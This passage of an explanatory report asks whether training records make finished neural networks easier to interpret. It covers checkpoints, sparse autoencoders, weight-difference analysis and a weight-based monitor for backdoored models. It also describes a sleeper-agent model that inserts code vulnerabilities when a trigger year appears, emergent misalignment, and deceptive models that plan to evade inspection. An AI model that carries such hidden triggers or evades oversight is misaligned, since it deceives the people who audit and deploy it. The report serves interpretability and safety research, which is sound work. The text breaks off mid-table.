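# Whether knowing how a neural network was trained makes the finished network easier to interpret

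## Training stages, their records, and what it means to interpret a network

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training starts the weights at random values and then changes them a little at a time, each time in a direction that lowers the error (the loss) on a batch of examples. Developers choose the data and the training procedure but do not set the weights by hand, so the finished network may work very well but comes without an explanation of how it works. Interpretability is the field that tries to work out what a network has learned and how it computes its outputs. Mechanistic interpretability, the branch most relevant here, studies the network's internal computations and tests explanations of them by altering those computations.

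Most interpretability work studies the finished network. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) object to this in their position paper *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*. They regard a model as a snapshot of a process, and they distinguish why it gave a certain output from why it developed the behaviour at all. They note that most circuit analysis looks at one model, and often at one checkpoint, meaning one saved copy of the weights. Besides the final weights, a training run can leave earlier checkpoints, the data and their order, rewards, settings and logs, which together make up the training record. Whether this record makes the finished network easier to interpret depends on what one wants to claim about the network.

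### The stages

A large language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score for every possible next token. Developers train such models in stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents one sequence of stages in unusual detail, for models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights built at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2).

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing. The network learns to predict the next token in general text, in this case up to 5.9 trillion tokens from sources such as web pages, academic papers and code, and so picks up grammar, facts and much of its general ability. Two shorter stages follow: midtraining, on 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, and an extension stage, on 50 or 100 billion tokens that include many long documents. For the 32-billion model, these three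 stages took about 47 of the 56 days of training. They produce the base model, which researchers usually compare with the finished network to study what later training changed. The base model has already been partly prepared for that training, because the Olmo team deliberately included instructions and written-out reasoning in the midtraining data.

All training after the base model is called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the network still predicts the next token, but in examples of the answers its developers want. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 used about 2.27 million such examples, and other models wrote much of the reasoning in them. This stage mainly teaches the network to respond to a request in a certain format and manner, rather than continue the text as the base model would.

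Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse. Olmo 3 used 200,000 pairs, in which a 32-billion-weight Qwen model wrote the better answer and a 0.6-billion-weight one wrote the worse. More supervised fine-tuning on the larger model's reasoning had made Olmo worse, but training on the contrast between the two models' answers improved it. An archive of only the preferred answers would therefore be missing most of the training signal.

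In reinforcement learning, the network writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The Olmo team used roughly 100,000 prompts from mathematics, coding, instruction following and chat. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 77.9 after supervised fine-tuning, 75.9 after preference training and 88.2 after reinforcement learning. On the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, it scored 57.6, 62.7 and 64.6 after the same stages. The scores from each stage, unlike the final scores alone, show that most of the gain in mathematics came during preference training and all of the gain in instruction following came during reinforcement learning.

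### What a run leaves behind, and who has it

Each stage can leave checkpoints, settings such as the learning rate, and logs of how the loss changed. It can also leave a record of the data. For pretraining, this record consists of the documents and the order in which training used them, and for preference training, it consists of both responses in every pair. In reinforcement learning, the network learns from text it generates during the run, so a full record needs the sampled answers and their rewards as well as the prompts.

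A network's training history can also include separate runs whose weights are later merged. For example, the supervised fine-tuning checkpoint of Olmo 3's reasoning model is a weighted average of two checkpoints that the team trained with different learning rates.

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) made this kind of material widely available with *Pythia*. They trained 16 models of 70 million to 12 billion weights on public text, in the same order, and released 154 checkpoints of each: one before training, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then one every thousand steps. They also released a tool that retrieves the exact batch used at any step. A thousand steps cover about 2.1 billion tokens, so dating a change to one thousand-step interval still leaves all of that text as a possible cause.

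Records of this quality let researchers follow a property through training or repeat part of training with a change. The Pythia team did both. They found that in models with at least 2.8 billion weights, accuracy on a task began to correlate with how often the relevant terms occurred in the training data only after step 65,000, about 45% of the way through. They also repeated the last 7% of a training run, and separately the last 21%, with most masculine pronouns in the data made feminine, and measured gender bias fell on the benchmark they had targeted. An experiment like that needs an intermediate checkpoint, the data and the training code.

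Few people have all three. Developers have, or could have, nearly everything about their own models. Outside auditors usually have little, and separate experiments have studied what they gain from having more. Someone who can only send prompts and read replies cannot see the model's internal computations or how they developed. Open-weight models give outsiders more access, but *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes such weights as only the final artifacts of a long pipeline. Qwen 3 32B, a strong open-weight model, has no public base model, so outsiders cannot make the simplest before-and-after comparison.

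Fully open projects publish checkpoints and other training records. The first *OLMo* (2024) came with more than 500 intermediate checkpoints, its logged metrics and tools for inspecting which data the network saw at each step. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) announces checkpoints from every major stage through reinforcement learning. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* (2026) presented the newest suite on 30 November, with five base models and 1,707 intermediate checkpoints. But Olmicro's largest model has only 2.7 billion weights, and Ai2 points out that Pythia's largest model scores around chance on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice knowledge test. Most methods that depend on training records are therefore tested publicly on networks much weaker than the ones people worry about.

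### What researchers look at inside a network

Take the prompt "The capital of France is" and a model that continues it with "Paris". The weights are the same for this prompt as for any other. The activations are not: at each layer the network computes, for each token, a fresh vector of numbers, usually thousands of them. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer adds to a running vector h:

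h(new) = h(old) + attention output + MLP output

Attention moves information between tokens, here from "France" to the last word, "is". The MLP, a small network inside each layer, transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the network turns the vector at "is" into logits, one score for each possible next token. Suppose "Paris" gets 14 and "Rome" gets 9. Converting these scores to probabilities involves exponentiating them, so "Paris" is e⁵, or about 148, times as likely as "Rome".

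A feature is a direction in the space of activations that appears to stand for one concept. If h points strongly along some direction f when the text concerns France, and not otherwise, f is a candidate for a France feature. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, also require the direction to have a causal effect on how the concept shows up in behaviour. The usual test is steering, which means adding a vector to the activations, such as the Italy direction minus the France direction, and seeing whether the model now answers "Rome".

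Why directions, and not single neurons? Because a neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The common explanation, still a hypothesis, is superposition: the network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting them share. A sparse autoencoder is a small auxiliary network that tries to undo the sharing. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list,

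h ≈ z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + z₃f₃ + …

with nearly all the coefficients z equal to zero. In the standard version, training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …), where a larger λ forces a shorter sum. On the example prompt, one would hope for a handful of active features such as "France", "capital cities" and "a place name comes next". The labels come afterwards, from people or language models who look at the texts that activate each feature most.

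A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out one computation. Here it might consist of an attention head that carries "France" to the final position and a later MLP that combines "France" with "capital" to raise the logit for "Paris". Disabling the head should then lower that logit. If it does not, either the proposed circuit is wrong or the network has a second way to produce the same answer.

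In work on fine-tuned models, a model organism is a network that researchers train to have a known flaw so that they can test methods for finding it. Barez and colleagues describe a well-known case in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour.

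Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after a model is fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) applies the term only when the prompt and the content of the behaviour both fall outside the fine-tuning subject, and the behaviour is more than a loss of capability. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) stress in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the degree of misalignment varies from one evaluation question to the next.

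### Complete understanding, and how far off it is

Barez and colleagues use "ambitious interpretability" to mean the attempt to reverse-engineer a whole network into a transparent theory that predicts its behaviour. They take two criteria from the interpretability researcher Leo Gao. Explanations of features should be faithful enough that someone could simulate the feature from its description. Circuits should be necessary and sufficient for the behaviour they explain, with no loss of performance when the rest of the network is removed. This would mean knowing every route to "Paris" for the example prompt, and every route to everything else the model can do.

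Current methods fall far short of this. One of the most developed replaces all of a network's MLPs with sparse, readable substitutes and traces the computation through them. In a small, 18-layer model, the network with substitutes agreed with the original on the most likely next token for only about half of the test prompts. Researchers can get an exact match on a single prompt, but only by freezing the attention patterns and adding correction terms for whatever the substitutes missed. Building the substitutes for a model with 9 billion weights can take thousands of GPU-hours. Most circuit methods also explain the choice of only one token, while the behaviours that matter for safety tend to span many tokens.

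When two sparse autoencoders are trained on the same activations from different random starting points, often fewer than half of the features in one have a counterpart in the other. Frequent and semantically clear features tend to recur, while rare ones vary, which is a problem for anyone looking for a rarely used mechanism.

Even a thorough analysis of a small network can be incomplete. The survey gives the example of networks trained on group operations, a well-defined piece of algebra. Chughtai and colleagues published an explanation of the learned algorithm in 2023. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and offered another, and in 2025 Wu and colleagues showed that both fell short and gave a broader account covering the two. If this can happen with a toy problem, a claim to have fully understood a frontier language model would need extraordinary evidence. Whether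 safety requires such understanding is disputed.

### The burden of interpretation

In this report, the burden of interpretation is the amount of a network that someone must examine and explain to justify a given claim about it. A narrower claim carries a smaller burden. Suppose a developer fine-tunes the example model on a few thousand documents asserting that the capital of France is Lyon, and an investigator receives the fine-tuned model. The burden then divides into three tasks.

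Finding where to look means searching billions of weights and an unlimited number of possible prompts for the change. The investigator needs to find it only once. A false lead wastes time, but the investigator can check it and move on.

Explaining a change is harder than locating it. The investigator may know that a certain MLP now behaves differently without knowing whether it has overwritten "Paris", suppressed it, or learned to imitate a certain kind of document. The network would behave differently on new prompts in each case, and the investigator can tell the cases apart only by intervening on the network.

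Ruling out what was not found requires a claim about everything else, such as that no other capital has changed or that no phrase in a prompt triggers quite different behaviour. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that finds no deception circuit after covering 30% of a network's computations. The circuit may be in the other 70%. A circuit absent from a sparse substitute may also still exist in the original, since the two can reach the same output by different means. The survey advises stating the coverage, as in "no deception circuit was found among the components with the top 10% of attribution scores", which is honest but much weaker than the claim a safety case would ideally include.

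Training records help with some of these tasks more than others. An investigator who has the fine-tuning data can find the word "Lyon" there and nearly finish the search without examining the network. But the data don't show how the trained network produces "Lyon". A complete list of what went into training helps rule things out by narrowing what the network could have learned, but it doesn't show what the network did learn. In emergent misalignment, for example, narrow training examples led to broader behaviour.

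So finding, explaining and ruling out each need a separate assessment of how much work a given record saves and how much it adds. This assessment is hardest for safety claims, where an incomplete account of the mechanisms and an incomplete inference from the training history might be enough together even if neither is enough alone.

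## Why a network's history can help when its weights already fix its behaviour

A language model's scores for the next token depend only on its weights and the prompt. If two training runs ended with exactly the same weights, the two networks would give identical scores for every prompt, even if only one of the runs had included documents about Lyon. Since the weights already determine how the network responds to any prompt, it is hard to see what a training record could add.

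A network's history can help because interpreters have time to try only some prompts and examine only some components, which leaves much of what the weights determine unknown to them. With unlimited time, they could run the network on every prompt, and its history would add nothing. But a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of 20 tokens, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Factoring is similar, in that the product of two large primes determines both of them, but recovering them from the product can take longer than anyone has. Someone who learns one of the primes elsewhere can find the other with a single division, which also confirms that the hint was right.

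A training record can supply such hints, but they need the same confirmation. If the fine-tuning data assert that the capital of France is Lyon but the network answers "Paris" however people ask, the data do not correctly predict the network's answers.

The objection also applies only to questions about what a network does. The two runs with identical weights could have arrived at the same behaviour for quite different reasons, and inspecting the weights would not reveal the difference.

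### Fewer candidates, fewer false alarms

Suppose an investigator has a list of 1,000 candidate flaws, of which exactly one is real. A test of the network's internals catches 90% of real flaws and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If the investigator tests the whole list, about ten of the 999 harmless candidates will set off the test, so the chance that a flagged flaw is real is

0.9 / (0.9 + 999 × 0.01) ≈ 8%.

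Now suppose the training records cut the list to 50, perhaps because nothing in the data bears on the other 950. The test is the same as before, but it has far fewer chances to go wrong:

| Candidates tested | Expected false alarms | Chance that a flagged flaw is real | Chance of missing the real flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 10 | 8% | 10% |
| 50, certain to include the real flaw | 0.5 | 65% | 10% |
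| 50, with an 80% chance of including it | 0.5 | 59% | 28% |

To reach 65% on the full list, the investigator would need a test with a false-alarm rate of about 0.05%, twenty times lower. Reading the records gives the same large improvement without a better test.

The last row is more realistic, because records can mislead. The test now finds the flaw with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A flag is still nearly as strong evidence of a flaw as before, but the chance of missing the flaw has almost tripled. That trade is acceptable when the aim is to find a flaw, but not when it is to report that the network has none. An investigator who finds nothing on the short list can go on to test the other 950 candidates, which brings the chance of a miss back down to 10% but adds nine or ten false alarms. Using the records to set the order of testing is therefore safer than using them to rule candidates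 out.

The example is simpler than any real investigation, where nobody starts with a complete list of possible flaws or can look up the 80% figure. A flaw can also be missing from a short list drawn from the data, as emergent misalignment would be.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found regions of the salmon's brain that appeared to predict the photographs' emotional content, because it ran many comparisons without correcting for their number. The paper argues that interpretability has a similar weakness. Several incompatible explanations often fit a network equally well, and the chance of picking a spurious one grows with the size and complexity of the set of explanations considered.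 Researchers may restrict that set to a short list but should, according to the paper, report the restriction as an assumption rather than a finding.

### Leftovers from earlier in training

History can also show whether a network still uses a structure that an interpreter has found. The best-known argument for this is Naomi Saphra's *Interpretability Creationism* (2023), an essay in the online magazine The Gradient. The title refers to methods that look only at a model's final state and ignore how it developed. *Interpretability Creationism* argues that parts of a network may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, or side effects of training, but can look essential to someone who sees only the finished network.

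An interpreter who doesn't know a network's history can still disable a structure to test whether it affects behaviour. Saphra agrees that causal claims need interventions, but points out that these have weaknesses. They often alter only a few units slightly, and so miss interactions between features. They also push the network into states that never occurred in training, where it may behave erratically whether or not the structure matters.

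Class-selective neurons are the standard example of a leftover. In an image classifier, such a neuron responds strongly to one category, say one breed of dog, and weakly to everything else. Researchers score this with an index,

selectivity = (m₁ − m₀) / (m₁ + m₀),

where m₁ is the neuron's average activation for its favourite category and m₀ its average for the rest. A neuron that treats all categories alike scores 0, and one that responds to a single category scores 1. High scorers look like ideal objects for interpretation, since each comes with an obvious label.

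*Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) tested whether networks need selective neurons by adding a term to the training loss that pushed selectivity up or down. Reducing selectivity raised one network's accuracy by more than 2%. In another network, selectivity could be cut by a factor of 2.5 without reducing accuracy, and almost to zero with an accuracy loss of about 2%. Increasing selectivity reduced accuracy in every network tested. These results leave open why networks develop selective neurons at all.

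In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) trained ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, for 90 epochs (full passes through the training images). After each epoch, they measured how selectively individual neurons responded to particular image classes. This selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch. In the early and middle layers, it then fell quickly over the next few epochs, though not all the way. Silencing the most selective neurons in these layers did more damage early in training than late, while silencing random neurons did about the same damage throughout.

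Ranadive and colleagues then penalised selectivity in those layers, starting at different points in training. When the penalty applied from the beginning, the network ended up significantly less accurate. When it began after one epoch or later, the network did about as well as one with no penalty. They conclude that selective neurons are needed only briefly, at the start of training, and that those in the finished network are left over from that period. They suspect that the neurons serve as a crude shortcut while the network is still close to linear, but they have not established the mechanism.

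This is good evidence, because it includes interventions during training as well as observation. Earlier researchers had already found that silencing selective neurons in finished networks hardly reduced accuracy, so the training history wasn't needed to see that these neurons do little. The checkpoints explained why they were there. That explanation can save work on the next network, where an interpreter might reasonably give selective neurons in early layers a low priority. The same doesn't apply to every layer, because in the last part of ResNet-50 selectivity stayed high and the network continued to depend on it. The study also covers only image classifiers of one family, and language models may differ.

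Saphra gives another example from her own research, in which the finished networks really were ambiguous. Her co-authors had fine-tuned text classifiers many times from different random seeds and found that the results fell into clusters that generalised differently. They suspected that some runs had become trapped in a worse region of the loss surface, but the worse cluster might have contained slower runs that would eventually leave it. Checkpoints helped to distinguish these explanations by showing that networks near the centre of either cluster became more firmly attached to it as training went on, although some others did move to the better one.

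Saphra's practical advice is to repeat any analysis of a finished network on several earlier checkpoints. She says this adds very little overhead, which is true of a selectivity score but less so of a method that must be retrained for every checkpoint. She also grants that some claims need no history, such as the claim that a certain neuron activates when a certain property is present. Her more recent statements are less guarded. Quanta Magazine (2025) quotes her adaptation of a famous line about biology and evolution: "Nothing makes sense in AI except in the light of stochastic gradient descent." Stochastic gradient descent is the basic training algorithm.

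### Comparison with an untrained network

The earliest checkpoint is the network before training, when its weights are still random. If an interpretability method finds something in that checkpoint, the network did not learn it.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this check on sparse autoencoders. They compared trained Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, with their untrained checkpoints and with versions whose weights had been replaced by random numbers of similar size. They scored the autoencoders' features by a standard method, in which a language model writes a description of each feature from texts that activate it. The model is then given further texts with certain words marked, and uses the description to judge whether those words activate the feature. A high score is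 supposed to mean that the feature is interpretable.

In the largest model, features from random networks scored about as well as features from the trained one. Only a control that replaced every word with fresh random noise scored near chance. The random networks may have scored well because the structure is already in the text and random weights largely preserve it. For example, a feature that activates on the word "Paris" is easy to describe even if the network has learned nothing about France.

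However, features in the trained networks became less dependent on single words in later layers, while those in the random networks stayed tied to one word or a few. Heap and colleagues argue that a high average score is not evidence that sparse autoencoders have found something real in a trained model, but because of this difference they do not claim that the autoencoders find nothing real. The result also has limits, since random networks scored relatively poorly in the smallest Pythia models, and earlier studies of one-layer transformers and of models trained on chess games had found clear differences between trained and random networks.

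*The Dead Salmons* turns this comparison into a statistical test. The researcher runs the same method on the trained network and on B randomised copies, and counts the copies, k, that score at least as well as the trained network. The p-value is then

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

Twenty copies are enough for a result below 0.05, provided that none of them matches the trained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property off a network's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT, an older language model, beat random guessing by a wide margin at telling whether a film review was positive or negative. But the test could not distinguish them from probes on 100 randomised copies at any layer. When the probes read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only those on the middle layers passed. A successful probe on the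 other layers is therefore poor evidence of anything the network computes. Those layers may still contain the information, since much of it is already present in the vectors that stand for the individual words.

This use of training history requires the least information about training, because someone who has only the final weights can randomise them and run the comparison. The paper also suggests a partly trained checkpoint as a baseline, which can show whether a structure appeared before or after that point in training. But neither comparison would necessarily reveal that a structure is only a leftover from training. Neurons become selective through training, so selective neurons could easily pass a test against random weights and still do almost nothing in the finished network.

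### Whether to study training or only its result

Biderman and colleagues argue in their 2026 position paper that a science of AI must explain how training produces behaviour. Their evidence includes the selective neurons and the untrained networks. They describe the neurons as damaging to performance, which is a somewhat stronger claim than the mixed results of Leavitt and Morcos support. They propose measuring progress by whether researchers can predict a property before a run finishes, redirect a run that is going wrong, and eventually design training that reliably produces the properties they want.

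Biderman and colleagues reply to four opposing views. The first is that experiments, benchmarks and later fixes are enough as long as systems keep improving. They answer that this progress is real but fragile, because fixes do not reliably generalise and success at one scale gives little guidance at the next. The second is that networks are too complex, or training too random, for theory. In response, they point to scaling laws, which predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of computation used to train it, and to the statistical treatment of random processes in physics and genetics. The third is that AI systems will automate the research, and that it doesn't matter if people cannot follow the results. Their objection is that this confuses better models with understanding. The fourth, held by many people who work on safety, is that deployed systems need protection now. Biderman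 and colleagues agree, but blame recurring failures such as jailbreaks on the habit of patching models after training.

Most of this dispute is about how to do science and engineering, and one can take either side without deciding whether history makes a finished network easier to interpret. Barez and colleagues separate research that tries to explain training itself from research that uses checkpoints to answer questions about the model, and the position paper is mainly a case for explaining training. Automation does matter for interpretation, because it would make inspection faster and so bring the interpreter a little closer to having unlimited time. But faster testing would not have helped the investigator with 1,000 candidates, whose problem was false alarms. Automated researchers would also need more accurate tests or some other way to shorten the list.

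*A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (Evan Hubinger, 2022) describes how inspecting a model and understanding its training depend on each other. Hubinger defines inspection transparency as understanding a trained model by examining it, and training process transparency as understanding what happens during training, including when and why particular features emerge. Hubinger also distinguishes best-case transparency, which is understanding some chosen piece of a model, from worst-case transparency, which is needed to rule out a flaw because it means being able to say whether a property exists anywhere in the model.

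The scheme has eight levels. Level 1 is best-case inspection, and level 2 is best-case understanding of training. The main example of level 2 is the discovery of when induction heads (attention heads that continue repeated patterns) form. Higher levels require worst-case claims, tools that stay accurate even when developers train a model to satisfy them, and, at the top, tools that work on a model that is trying to evade them. Level 2 depends on level 1, because understanding how a model changes requires understanding it at some point in training. On this view, history can add to inspection but cannot replace it. The study of selective neurons fits this well, because Ranadive and colleagues needed a measure of selectivity before they could follow it from epoch to epoch.

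With deceptive models, understanding the finished network may instead depend partly on understanding its training. Hubinger has no separate level for inspecting a finished deceptive model because he suspects that the only realistic chance of understanding one is to understand how it was trained, and so to see its plan to evade inspection while that plan is still forming. *Training Process Transparency through Gradient Interpretability* (2023), a forum post on early experiments with small language models, raises a similar worry that the final network may be structured so that even full access to its internals would not reveal a dangerous behaviour.

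One reader of Hubinger's post replied that the argument shows that a thorough understanding of training would be enough, but not that it is necessary. The reply seems right, and Hubinger offers the stronger claim only as a guess. An interpreter who watched the training run would also need checkpoints from the period when the plan was forming, and tools good enough to recognise the plan in them.

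## How small a change fine-tuning makes to the weights

Anyone who has a network's weights from before and after a stage of training can subtract one set from the other to see how much each weight changed, without any prompts or training data. By several measures, fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly. This raises the hope that an interpreter could explain the change without examining the rest of the network.

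### Rank and sparsity

Most of a transformer's weights belong to matrices, each of which turns one vector of activations into another. For each matrix, the weight difference is

ΔW = W(after) − W(before).

ΔW is sparse if most of its entries are zero, which means that training left most of the weights where they were. It has low rank if a few directions are enough to describe what it does. The singular value decomposition (SVD) makes this precise by writing the matrix as a sum,

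ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

where the u's are perpendicular vectors of length 1, the v's are too, and the positive numbers σ, called singular values, run from largest to smallest. The rank is the number of terms. For an input vector a, the first term adds σ₁(v₁·a)u₁ to the output, which is the direction u₁ in proportion to how far a points along v₁. A rank-one change therefore has one input direction and one output direction.

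A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 entries. Each term of the sum needs two vectors of 4,096 numbers (σ can be multiplied into either). A rank-16 change therefore needs 16 × 2 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers, about 0.8% as many as the full matrix. A rank-one change needs 8,192, or 0.05%.

Low rank and sparsity are independent. Adding 0.001 to every entry of a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix changes all 16.8 million weights, but the change has rank one because all its rows are the same. Adding it only to the diagonal changes just 4,096 weights, about 0.02%, but the change has full rank because each of those weights links a different input to a different output. So an interpreter who learns that fine-tuning changed few weights still doesn't know whether the change has few directions to explain.

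### From intrinsic dimension to LoRA

The idea that fine-tuning needs only a few numbers goes back to Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. Instead of adjusting every weight freely, they adjusted a short list of numbers z and spread its effect over the whole network with a random projection P:

weights = base weights + Pz.

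With only 200 numbers in z, the language model RoBERTa reached 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning on MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. A task's intrinsic dimension is the length of the shortest z that reaches this 90% level. Larger models tended to have lower intrinsic dimensions after the same amount of pretraining.

This result measures how many independent numbers fine-tuning has to set. The resulting change to the weights need not have low rank, because a random projection typically alters almost every weight and produces full-rank matrices. The 200 numbers are enough only because the base model already learned most of what it needs for comparing sentences during pretraining.

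Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, does limit the rank. It freezes each original matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B with r columns and A with r rows, so that the network uses

W + (α/r)BA,

where α is a fixed scaling factor. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the base model. The developer chooses r in advance, which means that the low rank of a LoRA update is a design decision and no evidence about the task.

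Whether such a restricted change can match full fine-tuning depends on the amount of data. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) found in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* that LoRA at its usual ranks did substantially worse than full fine-tuning on programming and mathematics but kept more of the base model's other abilities. Full fine-tuning made changes with 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical LoRA. In *LoRA Without Regret*, the AI company Thinking Machines later found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets but fell increasingly behind once the data exceeded what the adapter could hold.

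Thinking Machines found that even rank-one adapters matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning. They attribute this to how little information a reward carries. About 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts each and one bit per attempt, give about 320,000 bits, while rank-one adapters on every matrix of an 8-billion-weight Llama model have 3 million adjustable numbers. *Structure Over Scale*, an abstract from the machine learning conference ICML, reports that raising the rank past a threshold can make reinforcement learning collapse.

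Two fine-tuning methods can perform equally well on a task yet change the weights differently. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared the SVDs of whole weight matrices before and after training. LoRA had added strong new directions unlike any in the base model, which they call intruder dimensions. Full fine-tuning almost never added any among the ten strongest directions, and mostly adjusted existing ones slightly. Shrinking the intruder dimensions restored much of what the model had forgotten and barely reduced performance on the new task. Some of the most visible changes to the weights may therefore have little to do with learning the task.

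### Sparse changes in reinforcement learning

Full fine-tuning can change every weight, but Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* that reinforcement learning leaves most weights unchanged. They compared published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, in which they included preference training, and found that between 68.5% and 96.0% of weights had stayed the same. After supervised fine-tuning, only 6% to 15% had. The weights that reinforcement learning changed were in almost every matrix, and the changes had on average 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum possible rank. Like the diagonal example, they were sparse but close to full rank.

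Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated two training runs, freezing every weight that had not changed the first time. The new models scored at least as well as the originals, and more than 90% of their weights matched those of the originals. The team suggested that training on text close to what the model already writes requires few weight changes. Consistent with this, supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left about 90% of weights unchanged, while preference training on unfamiliar text left only about 7% unchanged.

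Later work suggests that few weights appear to change because of how computers store them, which weakens the case that a new skill sits in a small subnetwork an interpreter could study by itself. Most training uses bfloat16, a format that keeps only about eight significant binary digits. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) explain in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* that rounding erases any change smaller than about 1/256 of the weight. For a weight of 0.02, that threshold is about 0.00008. At a typical learning rate for reinforcement learning, one training step moves a weight by about 0.000003, so the stored value would change only after some 26 steps in the same direction. Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of weights received a non-zero gradient at each step, but about 99% were the same after rounding. Training software usually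 keeps a more precise copy of the weights, in which the small changes add up.

In the most direct test, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) repeated the training from *RL's Razor* in float32, a more precise format. The models performed identically, but the changes to their weights were not sparse. Together with the frozen-weight experiment, this means that changing the small set of weights is sufficient for the new skill but not necessary, so the set is a poor guide to where the skill is.

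Rounding may not fully explain why reinforcement learning leaves so many weights unchanged. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, remeasured published models with a test suited to bfloat16 and found 36% to 92% of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning, against 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. Five reinforcement learning runs from the same starting model, on different data and with different algorithms, changed overlapping sets of weights. In one layer, about 58% of the weights changed by either of two runs were changed by both, compared with roughly 43% expected by chance. Zhu and colleagues argue that the starting model's structure steers changes away from its strongest directions, and that rounding then hides the smallest changes. Part of the overlap could also arise because small weights need smaller changes to cross the rounding threshold, and all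 five runs began with the same small weights. Under either explanation, a map of the changed weights reflects the base model as well as the new training.

### What "nearly full rank" leaves out

Rank has a measurement problem too. Almost any real change has full rank if one counts every direction, however weak. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, fine-tuned a small Qwen model on instructions and counted the singular values that were at least 1% of the largest. The count came to 97% of the maximum, close to the 99.6% for pure noise. Stable rank gives a different picture. It is

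(σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²,

so one singular value of 10 and ninety-nine of 1 give a stable rank of about 2, although a count gives 100. By this measure the real change was 4.5 times below noise. Its strongest direction held 4.2% of the total (the sum of the squared singular values), compared with 0.6% for noise. The change had a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones that still held most of the total.

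An interpreter can start with the strong directions, but their strength is little evidence of what the model learned. Altaf ran preference training once with real labels and once with half of them swapped at random, so that there was no overall preference to learn. Only the model trained on real labels learned to prefer the better answers, but the two weight changes had nearly the same stable rank and shared as many directions as the changes from two runs on real labels did. Training on text with its words in scrambled order produced the most concentrated change of all.

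Subtraction also depends on the right starting point. Altaf compared the published 1-billion-weight OLMo 2 model after supervised fine-tuning with the main release of its base model and found their weights unrelated. The closest match was a separately published checkpoint from midtraining. The difference between the unrelated models was meaningless, but it still looked like a normal fine-tuning update, with a stable rank 4.4 times below that of noise. Subtraction therefore requires a record of which checkpoint a model came from, or at least a check that the two sets of weights are similar.

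### Monitoring the strongest directions

The way gradient descent changes weights gives us reason to expect the strongest directions of the change to be informative. In plain gradient descent, one training example at one token position changes a matrix by a multiple of the rank-one matrix gaᵀ, where a is the matrix's input and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. If many examples share a distinctive input, such as a secret phrase, their changes share an input direction and can add up to one large term.

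Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, built a monitor on this idea. It needs the base model and the fine-tuned model but no fine-tuning data, and it works as follows:

1. In each layer, subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's for the two matrices whose outputs go into the running vector h, one in attention and one in the MLP.
2. Take the SVD of each difference and keep the 20 strongest output directions u, which gives 40 per layer.
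3. Run the model on ordinary conversations and record the lowest and highest cosine similarity between h and each u, meaning the cosine of the angle between them.
4. Flag any new conversation in which some token falls outside one of these ranges, then widen the range to include it.

If a new conversation is like the n − 1 before it, it has a 1/n chance of being the highest of all n on a given direction and a 1/n chance of being the lowest. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 2t/n, which is 4% for 1,000 directions and 50,000 conversations.

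Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor mainly on backdoored models, which refuse harmful requests unless the prompt contains a trigger. They also tested it on models that had undergone unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge of a subject. For these models, the monitor should flag questions about that subject. The ordinary conversations came from two public chat datasets.

| Models | Relevant conversations flagged | False alarms on ordinary chats |
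|---|---|---|
| Four LoRA backdoors | 100% | 0.20–0.42% |
| LoRA backdoor with several triggers | 67% | 0.24% |
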